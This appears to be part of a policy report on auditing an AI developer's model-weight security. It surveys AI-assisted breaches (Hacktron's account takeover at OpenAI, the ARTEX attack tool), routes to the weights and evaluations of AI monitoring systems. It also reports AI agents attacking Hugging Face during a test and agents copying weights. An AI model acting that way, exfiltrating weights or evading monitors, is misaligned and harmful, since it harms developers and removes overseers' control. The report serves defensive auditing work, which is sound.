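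A developer's suppliers hold some of its other secrets. Mercor recruits experts who help produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor confirmed a breach in which attackers came in through LiteLLM, widely used software for connecting to AI models. Unconfirmed reports said the breach might have exposed customers' datasets and details of secret projects. Project details could help a thief decide where to look for a model's weights, although neither they nor the datasets would give the thief the weights themselves.

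### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, closely resembles Fennmark's cloud partner. It suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the first was discovered on 6 October. Someone had used the company's internal credentials to reach customers' accounts. Investigators linked this breach to a well-known criminal group that works for money.

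In the second breach, on 23 October, attackers compromised a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used that access to run their own software on the machines, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks noticed and stopped the attack the same day. It did not name the attackers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

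News reports disagree about whether the attackers took models, partly because Fireworks changed its own account. In its first bulletin, the company said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models, and Infobae still reported this on 7 November. Two days later, Fireworks updated the bulletin to report an "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" in a small number of accounts, as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. Secrets here are the passwords and keys that programs use to log in to other systems.

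Journalists then paraphrased "incomplete models" in different ways. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers' personal information* lists customers' model weights among the compromised data, as does the Russian business outlet Инк. The Chinese journalist 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, refers more precisely to unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers. Greig mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data".

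We can conclude from the company's wording only that the breach affected some customers' unfinished models, not that anyone took a working copy. "Impact" might mean that the attackers copied the files or only that they could open them. "Incomplete" might describe a model still in training, which could already be useful to a thief, or a file with parts missing, which would probably be worth much less. An auditor at Fireworks would need to know which files the attackers opened, how much data left the network and whether any copied files would run.

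It is also uncertain which breach exposed the models. Claims Journal connects them with the first, and the quoted passage seems to do the same, since it corrects the bulletin about that breach. But 杨 gives a single list of stolen data for both breaches. The answer matters to Fennmark because the first breach would direct the auditor to the partner's own credentials, and the second to the companies the partner depends on.

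Even if the attackers took working models, the loss was probably smaller than if they had stolen a secret frontier model. Fireworks specialises in running openly published models, so many of its customers' models are probably adapted from weights that anyone can download. Fireworks describes the attack as LLMjacking, so the attackers seem to have been looking for keys and may have taken any models only incidentally.

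One of those keys came from Cursor, which makes programming software and had given Fireworks access. Инк reports that an attacker obtained the key, found further credentials and used them to publish a malicious extension. If Fennmark's cloud partner were breached, the auditor would have to consider what an attacker could reach with the keys the partner stored, even if the weights on the partner's own servers were safe.

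### How three researchers got into OpenAI

In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron reached the accounts of OpenAI employees through OpenAI's user forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse. They were working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws.

The researchers first used Claude Opus 4.8, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to look for flaws in the forum software. It found one but could not produce a reliable attack. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that night, and the researchers had access to users' accounts the next day, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. The new model took about three hours to produce a working attack, as CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems* reports. The researchers also used OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol heavily,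 according to HotNews.ro's *Cercetătorii au folosit Claude pentru a sparge sistemele OpenAI*.

Control of the forum mattered mainly because people could sign in to it with their OpenAI accounts. A second flaw let the researchers use the forum's sign-in data to take over some users' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Some of these users worked for OpenAI, and their accounts were linked to other services, including internal email.

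One employee's Codex account was connected to OpenAI's private code. The researchers submitted a harmless proposed change to that code to prove they had got in. They then stopped and reported the flaws, without studying or downloading the code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. OpenAI fixed the problem within about 14 hours of the report and paid them $6,500. The operation had taken less than three days.

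None of these reports describes Hacktron reaching model weights. CBS News warns of weight theft and suggests that an enemy state could probably get into OpenAI as quickly as Hacktron did. That is plausible for employees' accounts and code, but the researchers stopped before testing whatever protects the weights, so the case provides no evidence about whether an attacker could reach them. An auditor who found the same weakness at Fennmark would have to work out whether an attacker could use that employee's account, or the code it could change, to reach the servers that hold the weights.

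The case shows why an attacker may ignore a company's best-defended systems. A forum holds nothing as valuable as a frontier model, so a security team could reasonably give it little attention. But this forum was valuable because it shared a sign-in system with things that mattered much more. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the researchers, told CBS News that an attacker does not need to find a flaw in OpenAI's own code and can "go one step down" to a supplier's code.

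Pedhapati also estimated that the same work would have taken him two or three months alone, without AI. That is roughly 60 to 90 person-days, compared with at most nine for three people working for three days, so by his estimate AI cut the labour by a factor of about seven to ten. This is one experienced hacker's guess about a job he never did without AI, and his firm benefits from the publicity. But even half that saving would matter to an auditor, because RAND's classes depend partly on how many people an operation needs and for how long.

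### How far AI raises attackers' capacity

Hacktron's researchers were skilled before they had help from AI. Auditors of non-state threats equally need to know whether AI lets unskilled people do what previously took experts.

The most direct evidence comes from ARTEX, a free program published in July 2026 and meant for authorised security tests. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI models plan and carry out the steps. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that criminals have used it since at least August 2026, and that it lets people with little technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining administrator access in under three hours. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies and a commercial version remain available.

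South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. The gang had stolen about 8.2 million records, mostly with the AI hacking tool ARTEX. A group of seven is within RAND's limits for OC3, but the number of victims suggests that each attack took little labour.

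Controlled tests make it easier to see what the AI itself contributes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. However, the network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

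Criminals cannot sign up for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic restricts it to vetted organisations, but they may not have to wait long for something comparable. In December 2025 the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap between the best closed models and the best openly published ones at about four to eight months. That figure describes AI capabilities in general, and the gap for cyberattacks may be different. If the gap is the same for cyberattacks, openly published models would match Mythos Preview's April results between August and December 2026, well before the year that Fennmark's claim covers.

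Many criminals already manage without the best models. Cheap models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were the most common choice on the attackers' ARTEX systems that researchers examined. The FBI attributes this partly to cost and partly to the fact that the models have no visible restrictions when the user presents the work as a security test. A developer's refusal to help with cyberattacks may slow some attackers, but an auditor should not count on it to protect Fennmark.

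There is a serious argument against reading too much into these results. A thief who wants Fennmark's weights has to find them in an unfamiliar network, get past several separate defences and move a terabyte of data without being stopped. That may take weeks, and one careless step can end the operation. On this view, AI helps most with short tasks that have a clear result, such as finding a flaw, while a long covert operation still depends on people who know when to wait and what will look suspicious.

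Several facts support this view. Hacktron's researchers carried out most of the later steps themselves, and they had a version of Claude with fewer restrictions for authorised security work. The institute's test had no defenders, who are the main reason an attacker has to be covert. ARTEX is noisy and may trigger alerts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. One espionage group used it against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. If nine is close to the full number, the success rate was about 4.5 per cent. That rate is enough for an attacker who will take any victim, but much less useful to one who wants a particular company's weights.

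Speed may make up for some of the noise. Infosecurity Magazine adds that ARTEX can leave defenders little time to respond before the attackers have what they came for. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy. A team that gained the right access in three hours and met no limit on the transfer could finish in less than six. If this happened overnight on a weekend, alarms would help Fennmark only if someone was on duty to respond.

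On the evidence so far, the auditor should update the attacker profiles to assume that a small team with AI tools can find and exploit a flaw about as well as the experienced professionals in OC3, and can do so in days. The auditor has much less reason to assume that the same team can stay hidden for months. For Fennmark, that means giving more weight to fast, noisy attacks that start from neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services, where ARTEX is particularly effective. The auditor should also date these assumptions, because Hacktron's failed attack became a working one overnight when a new model came out.

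AI agents can also attack a company that nobody chose as a target. According to HotNews.ro, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Fennmark's claim excludes models that copy out their own weights but does not mention another company's agents. Fennmark and the auditor should decide whether the claim covers such an attack.

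### The unclear border with state-backed groups

Fennmark's claim also excludes "operations by states", but it is hard to say which operations count. A government may direct a hacking group, hire it for a single job, or leave it alone as long as its victims are abroad. The same people may also work for a government at some times and for themselves at others.

The Ding case shows how one theft can count as both state and non-state. Ding was an employee who hoped to profit from his own company, so he was a non-state insider under any ordinary definition. But under American law, economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Google had to defend against the same person with the same login, whoever stood to benefit.

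An attacker's tools no longer help much to tell state groups from criminal ones. Microsoft said a group aligned with China ran one ARTEX campaign, which tried to enter more than 2,250 customers' systems through a supplier, according to iAfrica. The South Korean gang used the same program for ordinary crime. The Times of Israel's *Chinese-linked hackers said to be behind recent security breaches* (2026) summarises a New York Times report in which US officials said in December 2026 that hackers tied to China had probably used an advanced AI hacking tool to enter several government systems, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks. A sophisticated attack is now a weaker reason to suspect a state, because criminals can download similar tools.

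The auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by asking what a government contributed to the operation. If it only promised not to arrest the attackers, they were more willing to risk being caught but gained no new way into Fennmark's systems, so they still belong in OC3. If it intercepted communications for them or used its legal powers to force a supplier to cooperate, they had resources that a private group could not buy, so OC4 fits better.

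Fennmark should reword its exclusion to match, so that it covers only "operations that depend on resources only a state can provide". At present, the company could answer any theft by blaming a foreign government, and investigators might need months to show otherwise. The thief's identity would matter much less under the new wording. For example, the claim would fail if a government's hackers got the weights through an old supplier portal that any competent gang could have used.

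## Choosing auditors and settling their access

Fennmark now has a claim to test and profiles of the attackers it must withstand. Before the audit starts, it has to agree with an auditor on who does the work, who pays, what the team may see, who picks the samples, what the auditor may publish and what happens if Fennmark refuses a request. These terms limit what the audit can find. For example, if Fennmark chooses every engineer the auditor interviews, the auditor may never meet the one who knows about a forgotten backup.

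### Competence, independence and money

A weight security auditor has to read a cloud provider's access settings, inspect a data centre and judge how a company guards against dishonest staff. The best-known assessors of AI companies specialise in how models behave, which takes different skills. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting a lead auditor hire subcontractors for specialised fields such as security, provided the lead takes responsibility for the result.

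A competent team also needs enough time. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate, up from an initial two, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the admission about the AI agents comes from the investigators' own report.

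An auditor who owns shares in Fennmark, or hopes to sell it other services, has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further than the Illinois law's ban on financial ties by recommending a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient one. From AAL-2 upwards, it also calls for auditors to have several sources of revenue, so that they can afford to lose a client.

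The simplest arrangement is for Fennmark to pay a fixed fee, but the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly and has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing significant commercial ties of this kind. The Accenture arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own conditions for outside evaluators, which include economic and operational independence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

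Donors can pay for some of this work. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But even an assessor with its own money needs the developer's permission to come back. Fennmark should therefore commit to the whole audit in advance and list the few grounds on which it may stop early, so that it cannot end the audit because the findings look bad.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

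*Frontier AI Auditing* defines its four levels for safety and security audits in general. Its sample conclusions concern model behaviour, release decisions and training, so the last column of the table is this report's own application of the levels to weight security. The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Main evidence | What the auditor could conclude about weights |
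|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | API access, an organisation chart, written statements, a few interviews | The documents reveal no glaring gap in the protection of one model |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Security documents, samples of logs, incident records, interviews in several departments | The controls worked as described in the places the auditor sampled |
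| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Authority to examine any system or decision, continuous monitoring | Known copies had the stated protection throughout, and serious concealment is unlikely |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Even a company determined to deceive its auditors would struggle to hide a copy |

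The paper gives two main reasons for audits of this depth. Companies have to keep many security details confidential, so the public cannot check them, and outsiders need expert help to interpret them. An auditor can also judge one system correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, a developer might protect its API well but its weight storage poorly. It might also transfer custom weights to a customer's data centre, where an audit of the main product would miss them.

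Fennmark's claim needs at least AAL-2, because an AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Those assumptions are fairly reasonable for the defences, because Fennmark also wants to stop thieves. They are less safe for past break-ins, which Fennmark may prefer to keep from its customers.

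A practical objection is that the higher levels may not be available. In January 2026 the authors expected AAL-2 to become workable by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, and thought neither was likely before 2027. A customer who has to choose a supplier this month also cannot wait for a multi-year audit.

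The levels are also an imperfect fit for weight security audits. At AAL-3, auditors get "white-box" access to all models, which normally includes the weights. That helps them study a model's behaviour, but it increases the number of insiders who could steal the weights. Fennmark can grant AAL-3's rights to examine staff, records and systems without giving auditors access to the weights. The auditor should then describe that difference in the report and not simply claim AAL-3.

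Cost is another objection, and some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might sell or carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Fennmark can limit the expense by starting with the checks most likely to disprove its claim, because only a favourable verdict requires the full audit. If the auditor finds in the first week that a technician at the cloud partner can copy the weights unnoticed, the claim is false and Fennmark can stop the audit without spending another $1 million.

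### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside assessors into their offices in 2026, so their terms are a useful precedent for Fennmark. Anthropic announced three tiers of access in October. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November and linked those agreements to the White House accord on outside assessment.

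| Assessor and developer | Subject | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial tests | More information; may publish without approval, subject to redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Access like an employee's; may publish without approval, subject to redactions |
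| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Records and saved versions of the model from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
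| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI; findings mainly for OpenAI's staff |

METR has the broadest access of any assessor in the table. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. The German technology site appdated places Faculty in the middle tier but says the partnership is at an early stage.

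Some of these exclusions would hinder a weight security audit more than others. An auditor can judge Fennmark's security without reading its customers' messages and mostly without knowing the model's architecture. Legally privileged material is harder to do without. For example, if Fennmark's lawyers commissioned the inquiry into a past break-in, its findings may be privileged. The auditor should then ask for the original logs and a factual account of what happened.

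Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and points out that large banks get whole teams with decades of established practice. A narrower question would need fewer people, but six specialists in model behaviour would still struggle to check every copy of a large developer's weights.

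OpenAI kept more control. It chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest people, and it may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the work but found that it fell well short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He noted that the assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages and will not check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

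Apollo also accepted a limit on what it can publish from conversations with staff. It can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo proves it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. If a Fennmark administrator told the auditor that the cloud partner keeps an extra copy of the weights, a similar rule would stop the auditor from publishing the rumour. That would be reasonable only if the auditor also had the right to look for the copy.

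None of these agreements is meant to test whether someone could steal the weights. METR's broad remit at Anthropic might allow such a test, but Anthropic compares METR's role to that of a colleague working on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The closest work is two three-week exercises in which researchers attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Some of the weaknesses they found might also help a human thief who had taken over an employee's account, but METR presents both exercises as tests of monitoring.

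METR's list of publications up to 5 November 2026 contains no title about weight security. OpenAI describes its earlier outside testing as covering model capabilities, such as planning laboratory work or carrying out cyberattacks. None of this work is a published outside assessment of a developer's weight security. Other firms may have assessed this privately, but customers cannot rely on reports they are not allowed to read.

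### Access without the weights

A weight security auditor needs broad access to records, staff and premises, but almost never needs the weights. To judge whether the cloud partner's technician could copy them, the auditor needs to know where the files are, which accounts can open them, what the logs record and which connections lead out of the building. The auditor can learn most of this from permission lists, system settings, logs and interviews. To confirm that a particular file contains the weights, the auditor can watch a Fennmark engineer calculate its hash, a short string that changes if the file changes. Nobody can rebuild the weights from the hash.

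The auditor should choose which machines, dates and people to examine and tell Fennmark only shortly beforehand. For sensitive systems, the auditor can sit beside an engineer and tell them what to look up, without needing a login. Fennmark also has to get its cloud partner's written consent before the audit starts, because otherwise it may have no right to let the auditor into the partner's building.

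The partner may reasonably refuse, for example, to hand over access logs that name its other customers. The auditor could offer to read the logs on the partner's screen or accept a copy with those names blanked out. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends quick, independent mediation for such disputes. If a company refuses without adequate justification, the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against the claim (an "adverse inference").

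The auditor should not take the adverse inference so far as to report that a technician copied the weights, because a refusal does not prove that. But Fennmark's claim covers every copy, so the auditor cannot endorse it while one copy remains unexamined. The contract should include this rule and require the auditor to list every refused request in the report, so that Fennmark can refuse a request but cannot get a favourable verdict by doing so.

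### The auditor as a way in

Attackers may find it easier to steal from an auditor than from a developer. In March 2026 thieves stole a key that METR used to run publicly available models. They used it for three weeks and spent about $600,000 in credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. In May others systematically probed METR's public systems. METR (2026) believes that neither group reached sensitive information. The March thieves seem to have wanted free use of AI models, but a gang that wanted Fennmark's weights could look for an auditor's login in the same way.

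Even if an auditor has no login to the developer's systems, its notes could help a thief. By the end of the work, they may show where every copy of the weights is stored and which defences are weakest, which would save a thief months. An auditor should therefore follow the security rules it recommends to clients. METR, for example, sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", partly to limit how much any one insider knows.

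RUSI's 2026 paper has the most systematic treatment of these risks. It lists seven: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, tampering with a model, bypassing its safety features, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the work has finished. It rates how severe each risk is for different types of access, from asking the model simple questions to accessing its internals and computing infrastructure. Google supported the project. The paper is about evaluators of models, so a weight security auditor has to adapt it.

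The adaptation is mostly favourable, because an auditor who never queries the model or opens the weights avoids several of these risks. Stolen credentials, accidental exposure and lingering access remain. RUSI sorts its safeguards into technical, procedural and contractual measures, makes developers, evaluators or both responsible for each, and bases them on six established principles. Applied to Fennmark, these could mean:

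- **Least privilege:** the auditor's accounts can read settings and logs but cannot open the weights.
- **Need to know:** only the team members who study the network see its full plan.
- **Data minimisation:** the team takes notes on a log and leaves the log itself at Fennmark.
- **Time-bound access:** the accounts stop working on the last day of fieldwork.
- **Assume breach:** Fennmark monitors the auditor's accounts as if a thief might already control them.
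- **Proportionality:** stricter rules apply to the systems closest to the weights.

Fennmark could also require the team to work on site with company computers. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research accepted such terms when they tested OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises.

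These precautions can weaken an audit. If Fennmark can watch every search on the auditor's computer, its staff can guess which machine the auditor will examine next and fix any problems there first. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for secure test environments where the audited company can neither observe nor influence the tests. As a compromise, a small Fennmark security team with no role in the systems under audit could monitor the auditor's accounts and tell no one else what it sees until fieldwork ends.

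### Publishing findings without helping thieves

Customers need to know whether the audit supported Fennmark's claim, but not which server is weakest. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends full reports for boards, executives and sometimes regulators, with a summary or redacted version for everyone else. For weight security, Fennmark and the auditor could divide the material into a public verdict, a confidential annex and a dated list of repairs.

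The public part should give the exact claim, the dates of the work, the people involved, the assurance level, the places the auditor examined and the requests Fennmark refused. None of this helps a thief much. Machine names, network plans, software versions and the steps of any successful attack should go in the annex. Fennmark's board should receive the annex, and a large customer might read it on Fennmark's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

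METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI shows what can go wrong with a two-part report. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, so outside readers had no good way to tell whether a redaction hid a password or an embarrassing result. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

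METR's terms at Anthropic offer a better model for redactions. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the contents. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons given, the balance between company and public interests, and their materiality, meaning whether the missing text would change a reader's conclusion. Materiality matters most to a Fennmark customer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states in one sentence that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

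The list of repairs should show who confirmed each one, so that readers don't mistake the company's word for the auditor's:

| Public description | Date of finding | Date of repair | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's employee had more access than the job required | 6 March 2028 | 13 March 2028 | Auditor, 20 March 2028 |
| Some alarms did not reach staff on duty | 9 March 2028 | 3 April 2028 | Fennmark only |

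Fennmark will want to delay publication until the repairs are finished, and when a weakness is serious, a short delay protects everyone. But an open-ended delay would let Fennmark keep advertising a claim that the auditor had already disproved. The contract should set a deadline, perhaps 90 days after the auditor reports a weakness. If the repair isn't ready by then, the auditor can publish that the claim failed without saying where or how. Thieves would learn that a weakness exists, but customers would also know not to rely on the claim.

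## Finding every copy of the weights and every route to it

Fennmark's claim covers every copy of its weights, so one copy on a forgotten machine could make the claim false even if the company protects the rest well. The auditor therefore starts the fieldwork by finding the copies, then works out how each kind of attacker could reach them.

### What belongs on the inventory

Developers copy weights constantly in the course of normal work. RAND distinguishes five environments where a company may have to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public API, and "on-premises" deployment, in which another organisation runs the model itself. Fennmark's inventory would need at least these entries:

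| Kind of copy | Why it exists | Why Fennmark might overlook it |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | Software saves the weights regularly so that training can restart after a fault | Nobody needs most of them once training ends |
| Serving copies | Every group of machines that answers customers needs the weights | The number changes with demand |
| Backups | Fennmark wants to recover from a fire or a failed disk | Software makes them automatically, even for retired models |
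| Compressed versions | They are cheaper to run | They have different names and sizes from the original |
| Researchers' copies | Staff run experiments or adapt the model for a customer | A researcher picks a convenient machine and later changes projects |
| The cloud partner's copies | Fennmark rents extra capacity | The partner's own systems may duplicate them |
| Outside evaluators' copies | A few kinds of test need the weights | The evaluator may keep them after the contract ends |

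Checkpoints can easily outnumber all other copies of the weights. If Fennmark saved one a day during a 90-day training run and deleted none, they would take up at least 90 terabytes, and the last few would be nearly as good as the finished model.

Serving copies are the hardest to keep in one place. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to protect the weights of a running model, notes that developers spread these copies across rented processors, shared data centres and several regions. The copies stay the same across millions of requests, so a thief who fails in one region can look for an identical file in another. A running model's weights sit in the processors' memory, so the inventory should include every machine that runs the model, even if its disk holds no copy.

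Compressed versions matter because a thief has less data to move. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who has already broken into a server with unencrypted weights and has to send them out slowly enough to avoid notice. If Fennmark already keeps a compressed version, that attacker doesn't have to make one. The auditor should ask which programs at Fennmark produce compressed models and where those programs save them. Searching for the original's hash won't find these versions, because compression changes the hash.

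Lists of recommended controls can miss some copies of the weights. One list from RAND recommends a central inventory of "production" models, meaning those in regular use. A company that followed this wording literally would leave out its checkpoints and experimental models. The same list recommends regular backups of the weights, which are sensible but create more copies to find.

AI agents can also make copies. In October 2026, three US government agencies published voluntary guidance for companies that train and test highly capable agents. It advises them to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Fennmark's claim excludes models that copy out their own weights, but a human thief could still take a copy that an agent left on one of Fennmark's research servers,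 so the inventory should include any such copy.

A short inventory is much easier to check. RAND describes gathering the copies onto a limited number of monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other safeguards. RAND (2024), the press release for the weights report, listed this among measures that companies had not widely adopted but could put in place within a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping weights in the data centre where the developer trained the model and perhaps a few others, with security that another party can verify. The paper is about agreements between states, but an auditor assessing a company would benefit in the same way.

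### Testing the company's list

An auditor can visit each machine on Fennmark's list to confirm that the listed copies exist, but this won't reveal a copy that Fennmark left out. To find omissions, the auditor also has to start from records that Fennmark keeps for other purposes and check whether everything in them appears on the list.

An auditor can start with storage logs, because few files in a company are as large as a frontier model. The auditor can ask for a list of every file, or group of files saved together, above a certain size, and have an engineer explain each one. The threshold has to be low enough to catch compressed versions of the model. This search misses copies on machines that are not connected to the central storage system, such as a workstation under somebody's desk.

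Access rights show which people and programs may read the weights. A program with permission to read them but no obvious reason to do so may be making copies that nobody has listed. Network flow records, which show how much data moved between which machines, can reveal a transfer of several hundred gigabytes to an unlisted server. They won't show transfers made before the records begin, or copies carried out of the room on a disk.

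Purchasing data can reveal copies that are missing from the technical records. If Fennmark pays for AI processors in Singapore but lists no copy there, either the processors run something else or the list is incomplete. Outside suppliers issue these bills, so an administrator trying to hide a copy could not easily alter them. If the same administrators maintain both the inventory and the storage logs, agreement between the two is weak evidence that the inventory is complete.

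The auditor can roughly estimate how many copies are still unfound by using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose Fennmark lists 40 copies, and the auditor, without looking at the list, finds 30 in the storage logs. Fennmark had listed 27 of those 30, or 90 per cent. If its list contains 90 per cent of all copies, there are about 44 in total. The list and the logs together contain 43, so about one copy is probably missing from both. This assumes that copies missing from the list are as likely as the others to appear in the logs. Forgotten copies tend to be missing from both, so the real number is probably higher.

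The three unlisted copies in this example could mean very different things:

- One is a serving copy that Fennmark started yesterday, with all the usual protections. The register is slow, but the copy gives a thief no new opening.
- One is an old checkpoint on a research server that half the company can open. Fennmark agreed before the audit that an unknown and unprotected copy would disprove its claim, so the claim has failed, even if nobody ever touched the file.
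- One is a compressed version that an engineer moved to a private folder last month. There may be an innocent reason, but it could also be preparation for a theft. The auditor should tell the agreed contact in Fennmark's security team straight away, so that the team can preserve the logs before the engineer hears about it.

In all three cases, the auditor should find out how the copy was made. If a backup program made it automatically, the same program has probably made others. If the searches find nothing, the auditor's report should still name the machines and periods that had no records to search.

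### RAND's 38 attack vectors

Once the auditor knows where the copies are, they can use RAND's list of 38 attack vectors to help find routes to them. An attack vector here is a method that brings an attacker closer to the weights. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts said they knew of unpublished cases.

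RAND's scores run from 1 (up to a 20 per cent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points. The last column shows the highest score RAND gave any vector in the category.

| Category | Vectors | What the attacker exploits | Highest score for OC1 / OC2 / OC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Flaws in software, whether or not a fix exists | 3 / 4 / 4 |
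| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Passwords and keys, and people who can be tricked into revealing them | 3 / 4 / 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Weaknesses in the system that decides who may log in | 1 / 1 / 2 |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Wrong settings, weaker ways to log in and less protected copies | 2 / 2 / 3 |
| AI-specific vectors | 5 | Software for building and running models, or the model's answers | 2 / 3 / 4 |
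| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Tapped lines, stray signals from equipment and gaps in isolated networks | 1 / 1 / 2 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Buildings, hardware and devices | 2 / 2 / 4 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Suppliers' products, code and access | 1 / 2 / 4 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Staff who take bribes, give in to threats or join under false pretences | 1 / 1 / 4 |

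The number of plausible methods roughly doubles at OC3, where 29 vectors score above 1, compared with 15 for OC2 and 10 for OC1. Only social engineering (deceiving people into helping) and using a limited foothold to gain wider access reach 5 for OC3. Bribery and extortion, which an auditor looking only for software flaws would miss, each rise from 1 for OC2 to 4 for OC3, the largest increases in the table between those classes.

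Some of RAND's middling scores deserve attention at Fennmark. RAND gave "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" a 3 for OC3, or a 40 to 60 per cent chance, which is one reason to take the inventory seriously. Attacks through services and equipment a company uses score 4. Attacks through vendors with access to information score only 2, although both confirmed leaks of weights came from outsiders who already had the files.

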